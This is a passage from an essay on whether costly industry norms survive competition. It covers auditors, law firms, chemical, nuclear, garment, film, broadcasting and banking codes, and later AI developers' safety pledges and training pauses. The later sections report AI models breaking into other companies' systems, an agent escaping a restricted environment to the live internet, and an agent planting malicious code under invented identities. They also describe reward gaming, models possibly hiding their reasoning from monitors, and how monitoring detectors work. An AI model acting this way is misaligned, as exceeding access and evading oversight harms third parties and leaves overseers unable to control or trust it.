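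Large audit firms have become harder to punish since Andersen's collapse. Only four remaining firms can audit most of the biggest companies, so the threat of expelling one from the market is weak. In 2005, KPMG admitted helping wealthy clients with fraudulent tax schemes. A criminal charge might have destroyed the firm and left only three such firms. Prosecutors instead settled with KPMG for $456 million and charged individuals, but most of those individuals' cases were later dismissed.

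Political support for the inspector has also weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. In June 2026 the board itself proposed withdrawing parts of its 2024 rules on audit firms' quality control, including a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close the office that represented investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But in November it created five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

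### Who may own a law firm

Lawyers gave up fixed fees and bans on advertising, but in most American states they have kept a rule that only lawyers may own a law firm or share in its fees. Its defenders fear that an outside owner would press lawyers to put profit before their clients. The rule is costly because a firm that cannot sell shares has to expand with its partners' own money or with loans.

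The rule came under serious challenge in 1999, when the large accounting firms wanted to offer legal services. An American Bar Association commission recommended letting lawyers form partnerships with other professionals under strict conditions. According to the American Antitrust Institute's *Multidisciplinary Partnerships*, the association's delegates refused to change the rule unless further study showed that the profession's "core values" would be safe. Enron's collapse two years later probably helped their case, since it showed what could happen when one firm sold a client both independent judgement and other services.

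The ownership rule has lasted mainly because state supreme courts impose it on every lawyer, and a lawyer who breaks it can lose the right to practise. No competitor inside the state can lawfully gain an advantage by ignoring it. Unlike Virginia's fee schedule, the rule is also protected from antitrust law, which does not reach a restraint that a state's highest court has commanded. The two lawyers in *Bates* lost on that point.

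The ban on outside ownership of law firms is only a mild test of whether a costly norm can survive. Law firms need much less capital than factories, so they lose less by turning away outside investors. The ban also keeps out supermarkets, insurers and accounting firms that might take lawyers' business, so lawyers who vote to keep it may gain more than they lose.

England and Wales allowed non-lawyers to own law firms under the Legal Services Act 2007, and the first such firms received licences in 2011. Arizona ended its ban on outside ownership in January 2021. Both places license these firms and require each one to appoint a lawyer responsible for its compliance with professional rules. Outside ownership has not driven lawyer-owned firms out of the English market, where they are still the majority. In February 2025, Arizona's supreme court licensed a law firm owned by KPMG, giving an accounting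 firm the entry that the bar's delegates had refused in 1999. It is hard to tell from either place whether outside owners make lawyers less loyal to their clients, because firms choose whether to accept such owners, and those that do often handle different work, such as large numbers of similar injury claims.

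## Industry codes with and without penalties

The harshest penalty most trade associations can impose on a member is expulsion, and an expelled company keeps trading, whereas a state's highest court can end a lawyer's career. Industries still write codes of conduct. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them in industries that the public considers dangerous or unable to control themselves. Companies in such an industry share a reputation, so if one plant explodes, people distrust them all. Each company therefore gains when the others are careful, but can save money by being careless itself.

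### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and during the first decade the association expelled nobody for breaking the code.

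King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's total with the total expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

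The companies that joined were already dirtier than their peers. They also appeared to improve more slowly than non-members, but the evidence for this is uncertain. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, although that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start. The safer conclusion is that the code did not make members improve faster.

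The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the reductions sped up only among non-members, perhaps because critics shifted their focus to companies outside the programme. King and Lenox describe the code as a possible "smoke screen", since outsiders find it harder to identify the worst polluters if all of them can point to the same commitments. They also note that a trade association can repair a shared reputation through publicity, while a fishing village can restore its fish only by catching fewer.

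The association later added some of the missing checks. In 2002 an industry spokesman said it had replaced the old codes and required outside verification of a new security programme, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The trade magazine Chemical Processing later described compliance and audits as mandatory. King's study is therefore evidence only about the first years of the association's programme.

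### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced operators to inspect every plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed more than a hundred people for his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, and credits it with a large part of a transformation in nuclear safety. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

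INPO grades each plant and lets the chief executives see one another's grades in private. A bad grade is embarrassing and can be expensive. The nuclear engineer and blogger Jack Devanney says that a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to buy. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also requires all reactor owners to help pay for a serious accident once the damaged plant's own insurance runs out. If 90 reactors share a $9 billion bill, owners owe $100 million per reactor for an accident at someone else's plant, so they have a strong reason to want other companies' plants inspected.

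The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could act if these pressures failed. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

These penalties probably explain some of the difference between INPO and Responsible Care, but their members also faced different competition. For INPO's first two decades, most of its members were local monopolies. State officials set their electricity prices to cover approved costs, so a company could usually charge its customers for extra safety work, and no rival could win those customers by doing less of it. Members also lost little by sharing technical knowledge. Because an idle reactor earns nothing, work that prevents a long shutdown may pay for itself. INPO shows that an industry can inspect itself seriously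 when it has profits protected from competition and a regulator to call on, but it is much weaker evidence about companies that compete for the same buyers.

### Garments: from private audits to a binding contract

Clothing factories in Bangladesh and the brands that buy from them compete hard on price. Before 2013, many brands had codes of conduct and relied on private auditors to check their suppliers. A few months before the Rana Plaza building collapsed, the German firm TÜV Rheinland audited one of the factories inside it for a member of a voluntary business initiative. The audit report described the building's quality as good, according to ECCHR's *More for show than safety*. ECCHR, a human rights group that filed complaints about the audit, concedes that assessing the structure may not have been the firm's job. It adds that the inspected factory or one of its customers usually pays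 for such an audit, an arrangement that had produced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

Other audits failed in the same period. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Figleaf for Fashion* describes a 2012 fire that killed at least 250 workers at a factory in Karachi, three weeks after the factory received a safety and labour certificate. A better audit would not always have helped. The University of Aberdeen's *Social audits and modern slavery* reports that before a fire that year at the Tazreen factory in Bangladesh, Walmart's own audit had found violations of its code there, but Walmart continued to buy clothes from the factory.

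Three weeks after the Rana Plaza collapse, trade unions and clothing companies signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract. It started with 40 brands and had more than 220 by 2018, covering 1,600 factories, according to UNI Global Union's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* (2023). The Accord's own engineers inspected the factories and set deadlines for repairs. Brands had to make their suppliers meet these deadlines, negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable, and stop buying from any factory that refused. Alford's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* (2013) notes that Walmart and Gap, which later helped found the rival Alliance, had not joined.

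A factory has much more to lose if its customers act together. Suppose a sprinkler system costs $300,000 and a factory earns $50,000 a year from each of six brands. If one brand leaves over safety, the factory takes six years to lose as much as the sprinklers cost, but only one year if all six leave. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) reports that the Accord had cut off 96 factories in this way by 2018. Its inspectors had verified repairs to 74 per cent of the hazards they had found (97,235 of 131,953).

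The contract also bound the brands. In 2016, two global union federations began arbitration against two of them. IndustriALL, one of the federations, says it accused one brand of not making its suppliers fix hazards in time. That brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, about $13,000 each, and $300,000 to a fund for workers. The other settled for an undisclosed sum. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that both cases settled before a hearing and closed in July 2018, and that the arbitrators kept the brands' names secret. The secrecy spared both brands any loss of reputation. The Worker Rights Consortium (2018), a labour monitoring group, judged the procedure "too slow, expensive, and opaque", but thought brands had learned from it that their commitments were binding.

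Arbitration may have contributed less to repairs than the threat of losing many customers at once. The Alliance made the same threat to its suppliers, although unions could not take its members to arbitration. It closed in 2018 after completing 90 per cent of its repair plans, according to The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*. The Accord's 74 per cent is not directly comparable, because the two groups covered different factories and the Accord's total includes hazards that engineers found on later visits. But the Alliance's record suggests that a binding contract was not essential for getting repairs done in the first five years. Such a contract may be more useful for keeping brands involved after public attention fades.

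No experiment has tested the Accord as a whole; Boudreau randomised only the Alliance's enforcement of the safety-committee rule. On VoxEU, the economists Bossavie, Cho and Heath compared garment workers with workers in similar industries before and after 2013. They found that working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but by 2016 women's wages were about 25 per cent lower than expected from the comparison, and women were 19 percentage points less likely to have a written contract. These results combine the effects of both agreements, a higher minimum wage and other changes. They suggest that factories recovered part of the cost of safety from their workers because buyers would not pay enough to cover it.

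In 2020 a Bangladeshi organisation, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections. Its board includes factory owners as well as brands and unions. The Accord has since become an international agreement that also covers Pakistan. When this version began in 2021, 77 brands had signed. International Accord, which administers it, counted a record 300 in September 2026. At the end of that month, 248 brands and 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers were taking part in Bangladesh.

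The repairs are still incomplete. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) states that inspectors had verified repairs to 81 per cent of 156,325 hazards by June 2026. Such averages can obscure the most expensive problems. In November 2025, only 655 of 1,881 factories had fixed everything found at their first inspection, according to the council's *RSC Monthly Report November 2025* (2026), which attributes the delay largely to fire alarms and sprinklers. Other factories remain outside the system. A fire in the Mirpur district of Dhaka killed at least 16 people at premises that, to the Accord's knowledge, supplied none of its brands. In April 2026, brands and unions were preparing to negotiate a renewal of the Bangladesh agreement, which runs until 31 December 2026.

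### Films and broadcasting: codes that depended on market power

In 1930 the Hollywood studios adopted the Production Code, which restricted how films could show sex, crime and religion. It also banned stories of love between Black and white people, a rule few would now want to protect. The studios largely ignored the code for four years, because the Depression had emptied many cinemas and scandalous films sold tickets. If the code's officials objected to a film, the appeal went to a panel of producers from other studios, who had reason to be lenient because they might need the same favour later.

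In 1934 Catholic bishops organised a boycott of indecent films, and the studios feared that the federal government would start censoring them. The studios created the Production Code Administration to review scripts and finished films. A member studio that released a film without the office's seal faced a $25,000 fine. The rules had hardly changed, but films became much tamer within months, which makes this an unusually clean comparison of one code with and without penalties.

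Independent producers also had to comply, because the five largest studios owned so many of the best cinemas. The U.S. Supreme Court found that these studios had interests in about 17 per cent of American cinemas, but at least 70 per cent of the first-run cinemas in cities of more than 100,000 people. A producer who refused to make cuts could not reach the most profitable audiences.

The Supreme Court ruled against the studios in an antitrust case in 1948, and over the next decade they gave up their cinemas. In 1953 United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about seduction, without a Production Code seal, and made money from it. It did the same two years later with *The Man with the Golden Arm*, a drama about heroin addiction. The industry relaxed the code in 1956 and replaced it in 1968 with ratings that tell audiences what to expect.

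The studios' loss of their cinemas was one of several reasons for the change. Television was taking the family audience, and in 1952 the Supreme Court gave films free-speech protection, which made government censorship less of a threat. The code also lasted in some form for 20 years after the antitrust ruling. Still, a rival could hardly have released an unapproved film so profitably while the studios controlled the main cinemas.

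American broadcasters limited advertising through their own code, which covered television for three decades from 1952. Subscribing stations agreed to limit advertising minutes per hour and interruptions, and not to advertise two unrelated products in one commercial shorter than a minute. A station that broke the rules faced a weak penalty, the possible loss of its right to display a seal of good practice.

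The limits probably lasted because they cost broadcasters less than they appeared to. Suppose every station sells 10 minutes of advertising an hour at 100 a minute and earns 1,000. One station that sells 12 minutes at that price earns 1,200. But if they all sell 12 minutes and the price falls to 80, each earns only 960. The limit therefore kept the stations' combined earnings higher, and advertisers paid more per minute. The Federal Communications Commission, which licensed stations, also used a similar guideline on advertising time, so a station that went far beyond the code risked questions about its licence.

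The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that the code restricted the supply of advertising time and raised its price. In March 1982 a federal judge held that the rule against combining products was illegal and left the time limits for a trial. The broadcasters suspended their advertising rules, then agreed to a settlement that ended them. As with the engineers' ban on bidding, a public benefit was not a legal defence. The commission dropped its own guideline for television in 1984, and commercials became shorter and more numerous. Congress restored a limit only for children's programmes, in a 1990 law that applied to every station.

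### Banks: a pledge without a penalty

A bank that refuses to lend to an oil company loses fees that another bank can collect. In 2021 a group of banks formed the UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Members pledged to bring their lending and investments into line with net-zero emissions by 2050, meaning that people would add no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than they removed. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members with more than 40 per cent of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). Its harshest penalty for breaking the pledge was expulsion.

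Large American banks began to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, and Canadian banks followed. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports that the alliance loosened its guidance in April 2025. The remaining members still voted in October 2025 to close it and leave its guidance available for any bank to use.

Accounts of the alliance's closure give political, legal and commercial causes. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) dates the departures from Donald Trump's election in November 2024, after he campaigned on a promise of more oil and gas. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) adds that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust rules. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) reports that, even before Trump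 took office, banks were leaving because they feared lawsuits.

The election and the threat of lawsuits explain the timing of the departures better than the commercial temptation to lend to oil companies, which had existed since 2021 without stopping the alliance from growing. A bank that feared only an antitrust lawsuit could leave the alliance and keep its own climate targets. Wells Fargo dropped its targets after leaving, but the other five major American banks kept theirs, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* (2025). This fits the legal explanation, although a bank that wanted to avoid political attention might have done the same.

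Commercial pressure may better explain why the pledge had changed so little. The Sierra Club, which campaigns against fossil fuels, found the banks' targets too weak and reported that banks had continued to finance new fossil fuel projects. If so, most members had not yet given up much for their pledge, and they had little reason to defend it once membership itself became a liability. A similar group for asset managers avoided closing by requiring less of its members. Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reports that the group no longer requires members to commit to net zero by 2050, which had been its central pledge.

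The codes compare as follows:

| Code | Who could see a breach | Penalty | Who was left outside | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself, and partly the public through emissions reports | None in practice | About two thirds of chemical plants | No sign that it sped up members' improvement; the association later added audits |
| INPO | Industry inspectors and the federal regulator | Embarrassment before peers, trouble with insurance, a report to the regulator | No American nuclear power plant | Since 1979, at first with little competition |
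| Garment audits before 2013 | Auditors, usually paid by the factory or its customer | Often none; at worst the loss of one customer | Factories whose buyers asked for no audit | Often in name only |
| Bangladesh Accord | Independent engineers, workers and readers of the published reports | Factories lose all signatory brands; brands face arbitration | Other brands and their suppliers | Since 2013, with repairs unfinished |
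| Hollywood Production Code | Officials who reviewed each film | From 1934, a fine and exclusion from the main cinemas | At first few producers; many more once the studios gave up their cinemas | In name only until 1934, in practice until the 1950s, formally until 1968 |
| Broadcasters' advertising limits | Anyone watching | Loss of a seal | Stations that did not subscribe | For television, 1952 to 1982 |
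| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Outsiders could read targets but not trace every loan | Removal from the membership | Banks with over half of global banking assets | 2021 to 2025, with little evidence of changed lending |

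## What AI developers have done with costly safety commitments

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop training more powerful AI whenever it could not make the result safe by its own published standards. It dropped the promise in February 2026. The banks' climate pledge lasted longer. Competition may not fully explain why Anthropic dropped its promise, because in August 2026 OpenAI, its main rival, stopped some of its own training under a similar rule, while some of OpenAI's investors complained that the company was growing too slowly.

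Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random in Gujarat, but nobody assigned these companies their policies at random, and only a few companies train the most capable models. Most of what outsiders know also comes from the companies' own posts. The text of a policy is good evidence of what a company promised on a given date, but poor evidence of whether the policy delayed a model's release or improved its safeguards.

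### Anthropic's pause commitment

The promise was part of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under it, a model able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, needed stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had described the first sets of safeguards in detail but left those for much more capable models largely undefined. Nobody could therefore know in 2023 how much the promise would cost.

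Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed exceptions from the start. The first version permitted looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was likely. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception. If a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

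Anthropic also made smaller changes along the way, which it records in a public log (Anthropic, 2023). In October 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter safeguards to a model, it decided that its security standard need not cover theft by sophisticated insiders, and called the revision minor. In Jindani and Young's model, norms weaken through small steps like these. But Anthropic also added requirements in the same period, including a new threshold for models that could help states develop weapons.

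Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026. It wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic had also hoped that such thresholds would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the American government had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, Anthropic wrote that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, citing a report by RAND, a research institute, that called the strongest level of protection against theft by states "currently not possible".

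The announcement does not mention the pause promise, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

Anthropic kept the stricter safeguards it had introduced. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Every three to six months it also publishes a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances. In April 2026 it added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so the sentence does not replace the promise.

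The best argument for the change is that keeping the promise would have been worse. Anthropic could have kept it and filled in the undefined levels with safeguards it could easily meet, but it wrote that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A pause by one company may also achieve little, as Gan's model suggests, and could let a less careful developer take the lead.

However, a promise to pause that lapses when rivals keep going does not apply when a company most needs it. A developer with no rivals close behind can pause without losing much, even if it has promised nothing. Competitors also cannot rely on a pause that the company can start or end as it likes. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to slowing down. Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment by 2026.

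The selection argument fits what Anthropic kept and dropped quite well. Anthropic says the safeguards it kept came at "reasonable costs", while the ones it was no longer sure of meeting might have stopped the company altogether. Better tests or a more helpful government would also have made the promise easier to keep, so competition was not the only cause. Anthropic never announced that it had paused under the promise, so no one saw it fully tested.

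### Permission to match a weaker rival

Other developers have clauses like the one in Anthropic's second version. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind has written that its use of some protections may depend on whether the rest of the field adopts them.

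The reasoning behind these clauses is that a safeguard does little good if a criminal can get the same help from somebody else's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), accepts that companies can sensibly ask how much risk their own model adds, but raises several objections to using a rival's model as the baseline. One is that a company can't easily measure a rival model's capabilities or safeguards, so it may relax its own safeguards by mistake.

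Some harms also grow with the number of users. Suppose two companies have 10 million users each. The careful company's model gives dangerous medical advice to two users in a million and its rival's to ten in a million, so 120 people get such advice in total. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards to match its rival's, the total rises to 200, so the stronger safeguards were protecting 80 people despite the rival's weaker ones.

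Standards could then erode in two ways. One company might abandon a safeguard and trigger the clauses of several others at once, or the decline might be too gradual for anyone to notice. If companies take turns matching one another, and each underestimates the previous company's safeguards by 5 per cent, ten rounds remove about 40 per cent of the original protection without any company breaking its own policy.

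The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. No company scored above C+ in the December 2025 edition. The July 2026 edition found that four leading companies had weakened or voided pledges to hold back. Because the experts rely mainly on what companies disclose, they can judge changes to written pledges more confidently than companies' internal practices. The finding also doesn't show which companies are most careful, since a developer that never made such a pledge could not have weakened one.

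### Pledges made to governments

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the evidence each had published. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders could find no evidence of compliance, though a company with excellent security may say little about it.

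At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. Publishing a framework costs little and is the easiest part of the pledge to verify. The more expensive promise, to withhold a model, takes effect only if a company finds that its own model is over the limit, and the company sets the limit and runs most of the tests.

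A promise of a specific amount should be easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI more intelligent than people. Outsiders heard that the team had never received that share only because people familiar with it told reporters in 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team in May of that year.

### A government contract

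In the same week that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it refused to lift its ban on customers using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The US Defense Department, which had given the company a contract worth up to $200 million, wanted permission for every lawful use.

When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which could also cost it business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to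 suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

The contract itself was a small loss, since its maximum value was less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which exceeded $11.5 billion. The threat to its other customers was far more serious, and Anthropic could not have known in February how the courts would rule. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend, so some of the public seems to have rewarded the refusal. The refusal is better evidence than any policy text that a costly norm changed conduct, because a large customer asked for the opposite and left.

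### OpenAI's two pauses

During an internal test in July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. It said it would slow work on Astra until it had the safeguards the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, it disclosed a wider pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had committed to pausing development at the Critical level and had never before paused any development over safety.

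OpenAI paused only part of its model development. It says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold when it published the post on 18 August. Smaller runs and tests continued, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout.

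The new monitoring may cost more in the long run than the lost fortnight. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the models it watches, though the figure varies a good deal. At that rate, monitoring $100 million of computing costs another $20 million, which a rival that does no monitoring can spend on research.

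OpenAI was under competitive pressure when it paused training. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays press reports that OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18 per cent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed that it had not caught up with Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the pause would delay later models but not those due soon, so the harm to the business would come later.

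Liu also reports suspicions that the pause was marketing. Some commenters asked whether developers would start citing safety whenever a training run went badly, since outsiders can hardly tell the difference. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but its post lists the break-in as one of two developments that made the work urgent. OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to stop, because a model that attacks other companies exposes its maker to lawsuits, and one that escapes its test environment could attack its maker too. It would probably have taken some of these measures without any framework.

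OpenAI's response to a later incident makes the marketing explanation less convincing. On 20 September, an AI agent in training that was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's filters and reached a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company stopped the run, then paused all training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which those models used tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

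This second pause was broader than the first, and it was embarrassing. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that it meant the security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. A company interested only in its image would hardly have announced that. On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed training after a pause of about four weeks, having tightened security and barred internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It has since released Astra.

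### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's models had also caused trouble. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems without permission during tests. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported more unauthorised actions. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

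Twelve days after that report, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it too had paused, stopping the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents. The pause had therefore probably begun before the company made its remark to Axios. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic's policy had not required the pause, which supports its view that it can be careful without a binding promise. But outsiders heard of the pause only afterwards, so they could not have checked it while it was happening.

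The post also describes costs from before the incidents:

- In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model, Mythos Preview, after the model had learned to game its rewards.
- In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them.
- It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features.

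Much of this work recovers at least part of its cost. A model that cheats on its training tasks is a worse product, and better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property. Withholding a finished model is harder to explain commercially. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, but did not release it to the public. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that only a closed network of partners received it, because of concerns about its hacking ability. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, though the announcement also advertised the model's abilities.

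Even a company that pays for inspections can fail to act on the results. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Boudreau saw something similar in Bangladesh, where the Alliance's records listed risk assessments that safety committees had never done.

Anthropic also discovered that in a fraction of its training runs it had accidentally rewarded or punished what models wrote in their reasoning, which it tries hard not to do. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who monitor them read it for signs of cheating. If developers reward or punish what a model writes there, it may learn to hide its real reasons. Anthropic changed its systems to make a repeat less likely.

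Penalizing suspicious passages in a model's written reasoning would make the model look better behaved, so a developer that leaves the reasoning alone gives up that advantage. The better appearance would also make it very hard for outsiders to catch a developer that broke the rule against such penalties.

### Calls for a common pace

The incidents led more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to sign an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow the development of frontier AI if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies endorsed the letter within hours. The Staffordshire potters had made a similar request in the 1860s,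 when they told the government that no agreement among themselves would work.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* called the pauses a good start but said such appeals let companies pose as champions of safety without doing much. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions. Some of Anthropic's investors, by contrast, wanted Amodei to talk less about AI's dangers, according to a press report cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), although another investor found the warnings credible.

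In September 2026, executives again called for a slower pace, outside evaluators were promised access to models, and six companies joined an accord at the White House. The promise is the easiest of the three to check, because evaluators know whether they have received a model.

The early record on access is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both arranged for METR to review the summer's incidents, and OpenAI also brought in Redwood Research, another outside group. But Anthropic released its next model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to AISI for testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's findings had embarrassed the company only weeks earlier. AISI had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its tests, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release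 Testing*. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to get the code approved.

That sequence looks bad, but American policy may explain it. The US government had restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 in June, and Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Anthropic says it is working to give more organisations access to Mythos 5.1. If American policy was the obstacle, we can infer little about what access British testers will get from the company's willingness to accept outside testing.

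Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 within weeks of OpenAI's August pause, but this is weak evidence about whether one developer's restraint slows the others. Anthropic had also paused some training that summer, and a model ready for release in September had probably completed most of its training before either pause. To find out whether rivals slow down or speed up when one company stops, researchers would need to know when each company's training runs start and stop, which companies disclose only when they choose to.

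## Which mechanisms could protect AI safety norms

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training for weeks in 2026 while their rivals remained free to continue. A large company can bear the cost of an occasional pause, but it would need one of the mechanisms that protected older norms to bear that cost year after year. Several of those mechanisms relied on conditions that frontier AI developers do not yet meet.

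### Will customers pay for safety?

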